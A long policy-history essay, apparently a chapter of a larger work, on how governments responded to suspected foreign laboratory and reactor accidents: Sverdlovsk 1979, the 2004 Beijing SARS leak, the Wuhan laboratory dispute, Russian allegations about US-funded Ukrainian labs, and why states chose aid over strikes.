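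The form of the anthrax at Sverdlovsk mattered more than its presence. A weapon needs spores fine enough to float and be inhaled, while a vaccine developer needs such spores only in small amounts, to test whether vaccinated animals survive. If dozens of people downwind of a military site had inhaled anthrax, the site must have been handling it as an aerosol, and the Soviet government would have had to explain why. The government could admit that a reactor had exploded at Chernobyl without admitting that it had broken a treaty, but admitting even a careless mistake at Sverdlovsk risked revealing a treaty violation.

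The cover story also harmed Soviet citizens by misdirecting part of the response. Newspapers and posters warned them about uninspected meat, and officials burned meat at checkpoints south of the city. But medical teams also gave antibiotics to patients' households, and clinics vaccinated about 80 per cent of the 59,000 people they considered eligible. Military personnel took little or no part in the response.

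The Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, had been the Communist Party chief of the Sverdlovsk region in 1979. In May 1992 a newspaper quoted him as saying that "the KGB admitted that our military developments were the cause". He gave no details, and the chairman of his own committee on biological disarmament then publicly doubted the claim. Russia did acknowledge that year that the Soviet Union had continued an offensive programme after the convention took effect.

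### How Meselson's team found the source

In June 1992 a Russian university let Meselson's team in to investigate the 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) explains that the KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so the team rebuilt the case list from other sources. They used a government list of 68 dead, drawn on earlier to compensate families, along with the names on gravestones and notes that pathologists had kept on 42 autopsies. They also interviewed the relatives and friends of 43 of the dead, and nine survivors or their relatives, to learn where each patient had been in early April 1979.

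Of the 66 patients who could be mapped by home and workplace, 60 fell within a strip about 4 kilometres long, running from Compound 19, a military microbiology site, to the southern edge of Sverdlovsk. Sheep and cattle had died of anthrax in six villages along the same line, as far as 50 kilometres out.

The evidence for the date came from five army reservists who lived and worked outside the strip but had attended daytime classes at a base inside it, starting on Monday 2 April. Airport records showed the wind blowing along the strip for most of that day, but from that direction in fewer than 2 per cent of reports during the rest of April. The first people and animals fell ill two to three days later.

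Meselson and colleagues then estimated how much had escaped, using a standard model of how a plume spreads. Leaving out a small correction for the height of the release, a person on the plume's centre line inhales

$$N = \frac{bQ}{\pi u \sigma_y \sigma_z}$$

spores, where $Q$ is the number released, $b$ the volume of air breathed per minute, $u$ the wind speed, and $\sigma_y$ and $\sigma_z$ the plume's spread sideways and upwards. At a ceramics workshop 2.8 kilometres downwind, the plume would have spread about 200 metres sideways and 74 metres upwards. With a wind of 300 metres a minute and 0.03 cubic metres of air breathed a minute, each worker would have inhaled about two spores for every billion released.

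About 2 per cent of the workers there died. If 8,000 spores kill half the people who inhale them, and susceptibility varies as it did in experiments on monkeys, a dose of nine spores would kill about 2 per cent. The release would then have been about 4 billion spores, weighing a few milligrams. Under less pessimistic assumptions about the lethal dose, it would have been about 150 times larger, or nearly a gram.

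In the model, the dose on the plume's centre line falls by a factor of 40 between 300 metres and 3 kilometres, but the total dose across the plume's width falls only by a factor of four, because the plume widens and reaches more people. This is a good answer to some doubters, who had argued that a leak from Compound 19 should have killed far more people close to the site.

The study established where and when the anthrax escaped, but not what Compound 19 was for. A laboratory generator could have produced a few milligrams of aerosol, so the release alone did not prove the American charge of mass production. It is also unexplained why there are no known inhalation cases among people under 24. According to a later paper, *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, the anthrax escaped because workers removed a clogged exhaust filter without replacing it, and the machines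 ran for several hours. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* describes the anthrax as meant for missiles.

Foreign governments could do little about safety at a site whose owner denied what it was doing there. Western help for laboratories in the region, including American money that later caused a separate dispute, came after the Soviet Union dissolved.

### Beijing, 2004: a leak that China reported

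Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), a coronavirus disease, infected about 8,100 people in 2002 and 2003 and killed 774. China hid the early spread. When the disease returned to Beijing in 2004, China told the World Health Organization (WHO) on 22 April, the day after a hospital blood test suggested that a nurse had SARS.

The nurse had cared for a graduate student from the National Institute of Virology, who had fallen ill on 25 March. The student studied a different virus, and doctors did not suspect SARS for almost a month. By then her mother had caught it and died, and the nurse had infected three relatives and two patients. The authorities closed the institute on 23 April and quarantined 862 people in Beijing and in Anhui, the student's home province. Liang, Zhao and colleagues (2006), in *Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome*, count 11 cases, including two laboratory workers who had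 fallen ill in February but whom investigators identified only later, through antibody tests.

WHO's *Disease Outbreak News* (2004) reports that a joint team from WHO and China entered the institute in full protective equipment on 30 April, eight days after the notification. The team found the case puzzling because neither of the two researchers diagnosed in April was known to have worked with live virus. By 18 May, WHO considered the outbreak contained but had "serious concerns" about how and where the institute handled and stored SARS samples, according to *China's Latest SARS Outbreak Has Ended, U.N. Health Agency Says* (2004).

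Staff had probably failed to kill the virus properly. They treated it with detergents on ice for 30 minutes inside a high-containment room, then used it in an ordinary laboratory without checking that it was dead. All four infected workers used that laboratory. Viral genetic material from the student's mother also closely matched a strain kept there. Liang and colleagues blame poor management and broken rules. Several of them worked for Beijing's health authorities, so they had little reason to invent a fault in a Chinese institute.

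WHO had no power to force China to give it access. Its regional office acknowledged that China had not shared all the details, but still praised the speed of the response and offered help with biosafety (Infection Control Today, 2004). China's government punished five senior disease-control officials, including the director of the national centre (Zhang, 2004, *Officials punished for SARS virus leak*). No foreign government seems to have demanded compensation or cut off research funding.

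Other governments had reasons to respond mildly. No case occurred abroad, and Singapore and Taiwan had each had a laboratory infection the year before, though WHO noted that neither had spread. In October 2004, three months after the investigators reported on the leak, France still signed an agreement with China on infectious diseases that covered a new laboratory for the most dangerous viruses.

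### Wuhan: a laboratory built with foreign help

SARS persuaded China that it needed a biosafety level 4 laboratory, the highest grade, which has sealed rooms and staff in air-supplied suits. Chen (2017), in *Summary on China's Bio-safety Protection Level 4 (P4) laboratory*, traces the project to a visit by the French prime minister in April 2003. The Wuhan Institute of Virology built the laboratory with a French laboratory in Lyon. Construction took 11 years and cost $44 million, and the laboratory received accreditation in February 2017.

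French officials were divided from the start. According to French press accounts published in 2020, some defence officials feared that China could use the building for weapons research. The same accounts describe a plan for about 50 French scientists to work there, which was barely carried out. France supplied the design but, as a result, learned much less about the laboratory's work than it had expected to in return.

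Americans were working with the institute too. In January 2018 the US Embassy in Beijing reported in *China Opens First Bio Safety Level 4 Laboratory* (2018) that it had "a serious shortage of appropriately trained technicians and investigators". Trainers from the University of Texas were reportedly helping, and people at the institute wanted more help from the United States and international organisations. The diplomats also complained of opaque rules. The institute had permission to study Ebola, but the government would not let it import the virus. The South China Morning Post reported that a second cable, sent from the consulate in Wuhan that April, treated the staff shortage as an opportunity for exchanges between experts.

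### One cable, two readings

In April 2020, after COVID-19 had spread from Wuhan, the Washington Post column *State Department cables warned of safety issues at Wuhan lab* (2020) presented the January cable as a warning that the institute's work on bat coronaviruses risked a new SARS-like pandemic. The State Department released the cable in July after a lawsuit. CNN (2020) reported that the cable's leaked contents had by then fed unproven claims by Trump administration officials and members of Congress that the virus might have escaped from the institute.

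The released text supports only part of that reading. The diplomats did worry that the new laboratory lacked people who could run it safely, but the coronavirus danger they described came from bats. Researchers funded partly by the United States had found bat viruses that could attach to ACE2, the protein on human cells that SARS uses, and the diplomats concluded that it was important to keep monitoring them. Censors blacked out several passages, so the full cable may have been blunter. The staff shortage also concerned the level 4 laboratory, but Shi Zhengli, who led the institute's coronavirus research, told the journal *Science* in 2020 that her group did this work at levels 2 and 3. Doing it at level 2 is arguably more worrying, because that level gives much weaker protection against an airborne virus.

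### Cutting the money

Since 2014 the main American grant had gone to EcoHealth Alliance, a New York charity that passed about $600,000 to the Wuhan institute over five years. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds American medical research, cancelled the grant in April 2020. NIH restored the grant in July but froze the money until EcoHealth met conditions that included arranging for outsiders to inspect the Wuhan laboratory. A small charity had no means of making China agree to that. In 2023 the health department's inspector general found that NIH had cancelled the grant improperly and that both NIH and EcoHealth had supervised the work poorly.

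In 2022 NIH ended the Wuhan share of the grant after the institute failed to hand over laboratory notebooks, and in 2023 the health department barred the institute from federal funds for ten years. American officials had tried something close to conditional aid, and it failed. The $600,000 was less than 1.5 per cent of what the new laboratory had cost to build, far too little to obtain notebooks that might embarrass the Chinese government.

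On 5 May 2025 President Trump extended the cuts beyond Wuhan. His executive order on the safety and security of biological research told agencies to end funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" by foreign bodies in "countries of concern" such as China and Iran, or in any country without adequate oversight. Such research could make a pathogen more harmful or more transmissible. The order also covered other foreign life-science research that might threaten public health or security. An institution that broke the rules could lose federal life-science grants for up to five years.

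The order keeps American money from paying for a future accident of this kind, but China can still do the research with its own money. The order also removes a reason for Chinese scientists to send reports and samples to American partners. Western governments learned what was wrong with the reactors at Kozloduy in Bulgaria partly because their engineers were working there. The case for the order is that the Wuhan grant had already failed to provide that kind of knowledge when it was most needed.

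### What is known about the origin of COVID-19?

The virus that causes COVID-19 could have reached people through animals or from a laboratory. The first SARS virus did both, spreading from animals in 2002 and escaping from a laboratory in 2004. The argument for an animal source of COVID-19 rests mainly on the many early patients who lived near or had links to a Wuhan market that sold live wild animals. Swabs from its stalls contained genetic material from both the virus and animals that can catch it. But nobody has found an infected animal there, and officials cleared the market before they could test the most likely species.

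The argument that Covid-19 came from a laboratory rests on two facts. The outbreak began in Wuhan, which has one of the world's leading centres for research on SARS-like bat viruses and is far from the caves where scientists had found the virus's closest known relatives. China has also refused a full examination of the centre's records. But nobody has shown that the centre held the virus, or a close enough ancestor, before the outbreak.

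American intelligence agencies disagree. The table shows the positions that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the agencies, published in June 2023, and the CIA's change of view in January 2025.

| Agency | More likely origin | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| National Intelligence Council and four other agencies | Natural contact with an infected animal | Low |
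| FBI | Laboratory | Moderate |
| Department of Energy | Laboratory | Low |
| CIA | Research-related, after earlier being undecided | Low |
| One further agency | Undecided | None given |

Low confidence means that the information is scant, doubtful or fragmentary. The number of agencies on each side is therefore weak evidence, especially as they share much of the same information and the Department of Energy and the FBI reached their views for different reasons. All of them agreed that nobody had developed the virus as a biological weapon. The dispute is about accident risk, unlike the one over Sverdlovsk, although American politicians have sometimes confused the two. German newspapers reported in March 2025 that in 2020 Germany's foreign intelligence service had put the chance of a laboratory origin at 80 to 95 per cent.

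WHO's investigators got less access in 2021 than in 2004. An international team reached Wuhan that January, a year after the outbreak began, and spent a few hours at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. Its joint report with Chinese scientists called a laboratory incident "extremely unlikely", but WHO's director-general thought that conclusion was premature. When WHO proposed a second phase that included audits of Wuhan laboratories, China refused.

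In June 2025 WHO's scientific advisory group on the origins of new pathogens reported that the weight of available evidence suggested the COVID-19 virus spread to people from animals, directly from bats or through another species. The group could not investigate or rule out a laboratory accident. China had not supplied hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, detailed information on the market's animals, or information on the work and biosafety of Wuhan's laboratories. One member resigned and three others asked to have their names taken off the report. The report's cautious wording seems fair, because missing laboratory records leave the question open but are not evidence of a leak.

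China's government maintains that it shared the information it had, that the 2021 report stands, and that investigators should look elsewhere. In April 2025 it published a policy paper suggesting that the virus might have appeared earlier in the United States, but it has offered no good evidence for this.

In June 2026 Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, released more documents. Under the heading *Fauci Funded Wuhan Lab Research That Sparked COVID*, her office accused Anthony Fauci, the former head of the American infectious-disease institute, of manipulating the agencies' assessments and lying to Congress. Fauci has repeatedly denied misleading lawmakers, and thinks the evidence leans towards a natural origin but doesn't settle the question. *US intelligence chief releases declassified COVID-19 records, alleges Fauci misled Congress* (Çebi Demir, 2026) reports that the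 agencies still had no definitive conclusion about the origin and that nobody had independently verified the documents. One of the documents was a 2020 assessment by an American weapons laboratory, which found conditions at the Wuhan institute ripe for a release. Even U.S. Right to Know, a campaign group that had sued for such records, judged in *Newly declassified 2020 intelligence assessment found Wuhan lab's conditions were ripe* that Gabbard's press release went further than the documents appeared to.

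### Lawsuits and retaliation

No government has taken China to an international court under the no-harm rule, but Missouri sued it in an American court in April 2020. American law generally shields foreign governments from such suits, with an exception for commercial activity. In 2024 an appeals court therefore dismissed the claims about the outbreak and kept only the claim that China had hoarded masks and other protective equipment.

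The Chinese defendants did not appear, and in March 2025 a federal judge awarded Missouri about $24.5 billion by default. He accepted $8.04 billion in lost tax revenue and $123 million in extra spending on equipment, then tripled the total, according to Tibetan Review's *US state moves to enforce $24 billion Covid judgment against China* (2025). The largest award over COVID-19 is therefore for cornering a market. No court has decided whether the virus leaked from a laboratory. The judge's findings of fact are weak evidence because nobody argued the other side.

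Missouri has begun looking for Chinese state property to seize, and Chinese defendants want the judgment overturned. The city of Wuhan, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the institute have also sued Missouri and three of its attorneys general for damaging their reputations. They want about 356 billion yuan ($53 billion) and an apology, according to NewsBreak's *Wuhan court begins hearing pandemic lawsuit against US state*. The Wuhan court held a hearing on 30 October 2026, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Corona-Klage in Wuhan*.

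In April 2020 Australia called for an independent inquiry into the origin of COVID-19. The Chinese ambassador warned that consumers might stop buying Australian goods, and within a year China had put heavy tariffs on Australian barley and wine. China said the tariffs were a response to unfair trade, but it lifted them in 2023 and 2024 as relations improved. A government may thus lose trade just for asking about a suspected accident in a powerful country.

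### Does suspicion turn help into accusation?

In the Wuhan case, foreign governments cooperated before anyone suspected a laboratory accident, and the accusations, funding cuts and lawsuits came once people did. The order was almost the reverse with reactors, where the large sums of foreign aid came after Chernobyl. If the Wuhan pattern held generally, help would stop just when there was most reason to give it.

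A confirmed laboratory accident doesn't always end foreign help, which continued after the Beijing leak. At Sverdlovsk there was no cooperation to withdraw, and some began once Russia had admitted to the weapons programme. Harm abroad can't explain the accusations, since the Sverdlovsk leak caused none. Whether the owner admitted the accident explains the record better. China reported the Beijing leak and the Soviet Union soon admitted the explosion at Chernobyl, though not the flaw behind it, and both got help. The Soviet Union denied the Sverdlovsk leak, China denies one at Wuhan, and both faced accusations.

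But a denial may be true. If COVID-19 came from an animal, China has no leak to admit, yet from abroad it would look much the same as a government hiding one. American relations with China were also already worsening, with a tariff war from 2018, so a quarrel over the virus might have followed even if China had shared all its laboratory records. In these four cases, the two governments that denied a leak were also the United States' chief rivals, so the effect of denial cannot be separated from the effect of rivalry.

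## What happens when safety aid is itself taken for a threat?

After the Soviet Union broke up, the United States paid to secure dangerous microbes in laboratories across the region. Russia accepted such help too, but later accused the United States of using the programme to develop biological weapons in Ukraine, and pressed the charge hardest after its army had invaded.

### Guarding what the Soviet Union left behind

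In 1991 Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar persuaded Congress to fund a programme, still often called Nunn-Lugar, to secure and dismantle Soviet weapons. Presidents George H. W. Bush and Boris Yeltsin signed an agreement in June 1992 that authorised the work in Russia, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The programme dealt with nuclear weapons first. Its biological work began with dismantling the Soviet biological weapons complex and later moved on to securing collections of microbes and helping countries detect outbreaks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Biological Security Engagement in Ukraine*.

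Kazakhstan inherited a factory at Stepnogorsk that the Soviet Union had built to make anthrax in wartime, with 20,000-litre fermenters and bunkers for filling bombs. The United States paid to strip out the factory. The United States also paid for a reference laboratory in Almaty, so that Kazakhstan could keep its dangerous strains in one well-guarded place, and for a similar laboratory in Tbilisi, Georgia, which opened in 2011 and is named after Lugar.

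In Ukraine the dangerous collections were mostly in ordinary public health and veterinary institutes. Barack Obama, then a senator, visited Kyiv with Lugar in 2005 and later described a freezer of anthrax and plague samples secured only by a string seal. On 29 August that year the United States and Ukraine agreed to use American money to secure such strains and the knowledge of how to use them. The United States would also help Ukraine detect, diagnose and treat infectious diseases, according to the Arms Control Association's *Threat Reduction Program Extends Reach to Ukrainian Biological Facilities*.

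The programme has since supported 46 laboratories and diagnostic sites for Ukraine's health and agriculture ministries, according to the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, the Pentagon body that runs it. The Ukrainian broadcaster 24 Kanal puts the cost at about $200 million. The agency also gave Ukraine's Ministry of Defence three mobile laboratories for tracking disease among its troops. This directly helped a foreign army, though mobile laboratories for diagnosing infections are of little use for making weapons.

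### Accusations during an invasion

Russia had complained about these laboratories for years. On 4 February 2022 its president, Vladimir Putin, and China's leader, Xi Jinping, said in a joint statement that biological weapons activities by the United States and its allies seriously threatened Russian and Chinese security. Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February.

In early March the Russian Defence Ministry published documents that it said showed Ukrainian laboratories hurriedly destroying dangerous samples. WHO, however, said it had advised Ukraine to destroy such samples so that the fighting could not release them. On 8 March Victoria Nuland, a senior American diplomat, told senators that Ukraine had biological research facilities and that she feared Russian troops might seize them. Russian officials treated her worry about an accident or theft as a confession.

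*Russia Calls Meeting of Biological Weapons Convention* (Quinn, 2022) reports that Russia took its claims to the UN Security Council on 11 March, 18 March and 13 May. Its diplomats spoke of at least 30 laboratories and of birds and bats that might spread disease. According to the Ukrainian magazine Focus, they also alleged a plan for weapons that would target particular ethnic groups. Many scientists doubt that such weapons are possible, because human populations are too mixed. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said the UN knew of no biological weapons programme in Ukraine, but the UN had no mandate to investigate, so her statement could not rule one out.

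### Russia's case in Geneva

Article V of the Biological Weapons Convention lets members consult each other about suspected violations. Before 2022, they had held only one formal meeting of this kind, in 1997, when Cuba accused the United States of spreading crop-eating insects. Russia sent the Americans a list of questions on 13 June 2022, rejected their reply, and on 29 June asked for a formal meeting.

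The main sessions ran from 5 to 9 September. They were closed to the public, but members could publish their papers, and more than 70 are available. According to Lentzos, in *Biological weapon allegations*, Russia focused on four matters:

| Russia's evidence | The weakness in it |
|---|---|
| An American patent that Russia said had uses in biological warfare, for a drone that would release infected mosquitoes | It belonged to a private inventor, and a patent does not show that anyone built the device |
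| Microbe collections that had little to do with Ukraine's common diseases | Laboratories keep samples of rare diseases so that they can recognise them, and some collections dated from Soviet times |
| A Turkish drone with equipment to spray over 20 litres of aerosol | Russia relied on a Ukrainian company's enquiry to the manufacturer |
| Pentagon money | Paying to secure dangerous microbes was the programme's stated purpose, and the 2005 agreement was public |

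The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Questions for the United States regarding compliance with obligations under Article IV* (2022) based its argument on the same agreement. Russia could quote the agreement's title, which mentions pathogens and expertise "that could be used in the development of biological weapons", but the title also says that the aim was to prevent their proliferation.

Only Russia claimed outright that the United States and Ukraine had broken the Convention. Lentzos counts eight states that thought Russia had raised questions worth answering, including China, Iran and Syria, and 42 that rejected the allegations. Another 12 supported the consultation procedure without taking sides, and 25 were silent. Fewer than half of the Convention's members attended. The BWC Formal Consultative Meeting's *Final report* (2022) records that the members reached no consensus on the outcome.

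The United States claimed a clear victory, but as one of the accused it could be expected to. Norway is an American ally, but its judgement is more useful because its diplomats had studied the papers that Russia submitted. They found no evidence of a violation and thought the papers strongly suggested peaceful cooperation.

### The first complaint to the Security Council

Russia then became the first member to complain to the Security Council under Article VI of the Convention. It proposed that a commission of all the Council's members, including Russia and the United States, investigate and report within about four weeks.

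On 2 November 2022 China and Russia voted for the proposal, the United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained. It needed nine votes in favour, so it would have failed even if no member had a veto. The UN Security Council's meeting record, *Threats to international peace and security* (2022), gives the reasons for the abstentions. Mexico was willing in principle for the Council to investigate a complaint, but it thought that Russia had offered no credible evidence, that four weeks was an unrealistic time for an investigation, and that Russia could not be "judge and jury". Norway abstained to protect later complaints made in good faith. India wanted a permanent verification system.

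The Russian delegate replied that Western governments had decided the answer before anyone could investigate. His objection was reasonable in general, since an investigation can find evidence that the accuser cannot get. But Article VI asks the accuser to submit all possible evidence with the complaint, and Russia said it already held documents from captured laboratories. If those were its best evidence, there was little reason to expect more from a commission on which Russia had a seat.

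### Was the claim a motive for war?

Russia was making the accusation before it invaded. Zanders (2023), in *The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention Confronting False Allegations and Disinformation*, describes a low-level campaign that had already lasted a decade, and Russia's joint statement with China came 20 days before the attack. Some Russian officials may have believed the claim.

But most of the evidence suggests that it was a justification. Putin's speech announcing the invasion dealt with NATO, the Donbas region and Ukraine's supposed nuclear ambitions, and did not mention laboratories. Zanders dates the escalation to shortly after the invasion, and Russia captured the documents only after it had invaded, so they could not have motivated the attack. If Russia had feared the laboratories, it would have had good reason to ask for an Article V meeting before invading. It could have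 done so at any time in the previous decade, but waited until four months into the war.

Kazakhstan, Armenia and Georgia also accepted American help with similar laboratories, and Russia did not attack any of them over it. The American ambassador reminded the Council that Russia itself had joined in this kind of cooperation for nearly two decades, including on biological threats. In May 2026 Ukraina.ru, a Russian state-owned site, remarked that the subject had quickly dropped off the agenda after Donald Trump returned to power and had only recently come back. If this one commentator's impression is right, Russian alarm followed relations with Washington more closely than anything happening in the laboratories.

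Russia's private deliberations are secret, so nobody can rule out that the laboratories played some part in its decision to invade. A more general fear of American military influence in Ukraine, the kind that preventive-war theory describes, seems more likely to have played a larger part. Russia mainly alleged weapons work, so even if it sincerely believed this, the war would not have been over accident risk. The war raised that risk by bringing shelling and power cuts to buildings that stored dangerous microbes.

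### Why a safer laboratory can look more dangerous

The Russian claims were false or unsupported, but the suspicion they exploited had some basis. A sealed cabinet that protects a technician from anthrax also lets her do experiments that would otherwise be too dangerous. Trained staff and reliable freezers help a laboratory do more, whatever its purpose. Repairs to Soviet-designed reactors also kept them running longer, but hardly anyone saw safety improvements such as new fire doors as a military threat.

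The political scientist Robert Jervis called a related problem the security dilemma. When one state makes itself safer, others may feel less safe, and the problem is worst when they cannot tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. Much of what an outsider can see at a laboratory fits either purpose. Some simple probability shows how little it should change anyone's mind:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{weapons work})}{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{safety work})}$$

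Guards, sealed rooms, foreign money and plague samples are about as likely under either explanation, so the fraction is close to 1. If it is 1.2 for each of the four, and they are independent, together they multiply the odds of weapons work by about 2. A government that began at 1 per cent would now think the chance was about 2 per cent, and one that began at 50 per cent would reach 67. Both would have reasoned correctly from the same evidence, and the suspicious government would be more confident in its suspicion.

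Equipment can help distinguish a weapons plant from a public health laboratory. Stepnogorsk had huge fermenters and places to fill bombs, which a public health laboratory does not need. Russia showed nothing similar in Ukraine. Its case relied heavily on which microbes the laboratories held, and still does. In June 2026, according to RIA Novosti, the Russian Defence Ministry said that an institute in Odesa held excessive stocks of cholera, tularaemia and brucellosis strains, while Ukraine's real problems were diseases such as tuberculosis and rubella. But the Americans set out to secure places that held dangerous strains, so finding such strains there is unsurprising. Excessive quantities would be better evidence if an independent inspector had measured them.

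Secrecy makes suspicion harder to settle, because a laboratory guarding against theft has good reason to hide what it stores and where, and a weapons programme would hide the same things. The 2005 agreement let the Pentagon mark information as sensitive and required Ukraine to keep it from the public. Such a clause is ordinary for work on dangerous microbes, but the accusers could also cite it as a sign of a weapons programme.

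### The accusation returns from Washington

On 12 June 2026 Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, announced evidence that the United States had funded more than 120 laboratories in over 30 countries, including Ukraine. In ODNI's *DNI Gabbard Reveals Evidence of U.S. Taxpayer-Funded Global Biolab Program* (2026), she accused powerful people of hiding the laboratories. Her office warned that war might damage the Ukrainian laboratories or let Russia seize them, and that some laboratories in the programme had done risky experiments with little oversight.

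The danger from the war was real, and Nuland had mentioned it in 2022. The claim of a cover-up is much harder to believe. According to the Kyiv Independent's *Tulsi Gabbard's last pass to Russia* (2026), the American government explained the programme publicly in April 2020, on a web page that is no longer available. Taking down an explanation makes an open programme look secret. Macias (2026) reports in *Gabbard says declassified biolab records validate concerns previously dismissed as misinformation* that Gabbard's supporters thought the questions about the laboratories had always been legitimate. The questions were legitimate, but asking what a laboratory stores is different from claiming that it makes weapons.

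The Pandora Report (2026), a newsletter from the biodefence programme at George Mason University, found that none of the four slides that made up the evidence came from a finished intelligence assessment, that one was a grossly inaccurate map, and that two had come from a Russian briefing. A week later the Russian Defence Ministry cited the release as proof that Ukraine had broken the Convention, according to Xinhua's *Russia says declassified U.S. documents support claims over Ukrainian biolabs* (2026). Russia was therefore partly citing its own material, which had gained credibility by passing through an American agency.

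### What openness settled

Openness about the laboratories established who paid for them and on what terms, and it gave governments enough material to judge Russia's case, but it did not change Russia's mind. Georgia had already gone further. After Russia accused the Tbilisi laboratory of weapons work in 2018, Georgia invited experts from other countries to inspect it. They reported nothing inconsistent with peaceful work, but Russia kept making the accusation. Such a visit shows only what a laboratory is doing at the time, so it cannot rule out earlier work or work elsewhere.

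A permanent inspectorate might have done better, because it could have returned unannounced and without the host's invitation. Members of the Convention negotiated for years over a verification protocol, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001. In doing so, it helped to block a system that could later have supported its own account of the Ukrainian laboratories. Russia says it wants a binding protocol, as its foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, repeated in September 2026. Its sincerity is untested, since inspectors would also have to visit Russia, which according to the Pandora Report is building a new high-containment laboratory at a military virology centre.

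In October 2026, Russia and 17 other countries asked the UN Secretary-General to review a separate procedure for investigating chemical and biological weapons, according to Sputnik's *Russia, 17 Countries Urge UN Chief to Update Chemical Weapons Probe Mechanism* (2026). The Secretary-General can start an investigation without a Security Council vote, and Norway argued in 2022 that the procedure must stay free of the veto. But it covers only the suspected use of such weapons, so it could not have answered questions about what a laboratory was making or storing.

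## Why did these cases lead to aid and pressure rather than strikes?

Nobody has found a case in which a government attacked a foreign reactor or laboratory to prevent an accident there. There are at least eight plausible explanations:

1. A strike would release the material that the attacker feared.
2. The owner could retaliate, in some cases with nuclear weapons.
3. The owner would suffer first from an accident, so it wanted safety too.
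4. The technology did not shift the balance of power.
5. The harm looked limited and unlikely.
6. The owner wanted money or membership of an organisation, so other governments had cheaper levers than force.
7. Law and custom stood in the way.
8. Governments recognised the danger only after the accident.

Several of these conditions held in almost every case, so a condition could be present each time without having prevented a strike. A better test is to find a case where the condition was missing and see whether any government used force. Another is to look at the reactors that states bombed because they feared weapons. If a condition held there too, it probably wasn't what prevented strikes elsewhere.

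### What would a strike have cost?

To compare a strike with aid and with doing nothing, suppose a reactor across the border has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster each year and will run for ten more years. Suppose also that a disaster would cause the neighbour a loss of 100 units. The chance of a disaster over ten years is about 1 in 100, so the neighbour's average loss from doing nothing is about 1 unit.

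Suppose aid costs 0.1 and halves the risk. If the neighbour instead bombs the reactor with fuel in its core, there is a 50 per cent chance of a release as bad as the accident it feared. Bombing an empty reactor releases nothing. Either strike also brings retaliation, which does harm $R$, counting lost trade and lost friends as well as any counter-attack.

| Choice | Expected cost to the neighbour |
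|---|---|
| Wait | 1 |
| Give aid | 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6 |
| Strike the empty reactor | $R$ |
| Strike the fuelled reactor | 50 + $R$ |

Let $p$ be the yearly chance of a disaster, $T$ the years left, $L$ the loss, and $q$ the chance that a strike causes a release. A strike is cheaper than waiting only if

$$pTL > qL + R.$$

Bombing a fuelled reactor could cause the same loss $L$ as an accident, so a larger $L$ does not by itself make a strike more attractive. Even if nobody retaliated, a strike would be worthwhile only if the reactor were more likely to fail on its own than the bombs were to break it open. If the bombs had a 50 per cent chance of breaking it open ($q$), the chance of an accident would have to be nearly 7 per cent a year, 67 times the figure assumed here.

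For an empty reactor, $q$ is zero, and a larger loss strengthens the case for a strike. If the loss were 10,000 instead of 100, the expected loss would be about 100 with waiting and about 50 with aid, so a strike would have the lowest expected loss unless retaliation added more than 50. The same arithmetic would apply to any technology whose failure could be catastrophic, including AI.

If the repairs persuaded the owner to run the reactor for twenty years instead of ten, the total cost of aid would rise to 1.1, slightly more than the cost of doing nothing.

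No government had reliable figures for such a calculation. In 1989 the American nuclear regulator studied the Cuban reactor design alongside a comparable American one. According to GAO, the regulator found their risks hard to compare because the necessary information was unavailable.

### Fallout and retaliation

Fear of releasing radiation is a good reason not to bomb a working reactor such as Kozloduy or Ignalina. The case is less clear for laboratories, because an explosion might burn some microbes and scatter others, but few governments would want to take that risk.

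The risk of releasing radiation does not explain why nobody bombed the reactors that had no fuel yet. Juragua in Cuba, Temelín in the Czech Republic and Astravets in Belarus were each under construction for years while a neighbour complained. The risk does not rule out sabotage either, since an agent could have wrecked a turbine or delayed a vital part without touching the core. No such sabotage has come to light, although a successful act might have been mistaken for an ordinary breakdown at a plant that already had many.

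The danger of retaliation is the most obvious reason not to attack the Soviet Union, Russia or China, and it would have been enough on its own. But Bulgaria, Slovakia and Lithuania had no nuclear weapons and were far weaker than the Western governments that wanted their reactors closed, and those governments did not threaten them with force either.

Armenia is harder to reconcile with the view that peaceful means of influence prevented the use of force. It restarted an old reactor against Western wishes, was not a candidate for EU membership, and still runs the reactor today. Armenia had no nuclear weapons, but it hosted Russian troops, so an attacker would have had to consider Russia as well as the fuel in the core.

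### The owner's own interest in safety

Owners usually bear the heaviest losses from an accident, as the Soviet Union did after Chernobyl. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Safety Issue*, which reproduces a page by the U.S. Energy Information Administration, says that an accident at Cuba's Juragua plant would have affected Cuba much more than the United States. The plant was closer to Havana than to Florida, and Cuba might not have been able to assemble emergency crews and equipment as fast as the Soviet Union did in 1986. A Cuban diplomat told GAO that his country had treated children affected by Chernobyl and so knew firsthand what an accident could do.

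An accident in Cuba would also have badly hurt reactor sales for Russia, the builder. Russia invited possible customers from India and Iran to Cuba to promote its reactors, according to Benjamin-Alvarado and Belkin (1994) in *Cuba's Nuclear Power Program and Post-Cold War Pressures*.

An owner's interest in safety did not guarantee a safe reactor. The Soviet designers knew about the fault in the RBMK's control rods for three years before Chernobyl and did not fix it. A reactor's neighbours also share its danger but get none of its electricity, so they and the owner can agree on repairs, especially if the neighbours pay, and still disagree about closing it. This explains why so much of the Western response was aid, and why the donors had so much more trouble getting reactors closed than repaired. It explains the absence of strikes less well, since a neighbour might still want to bomb a reactor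 whose owner refused to close it.

It also works badly when the owner hides the accident. Soviet officials presumably did not want anthrax to escape at Sverdlovsk, but they cared more about hiding the weapons programme.

### Weapons made the difference

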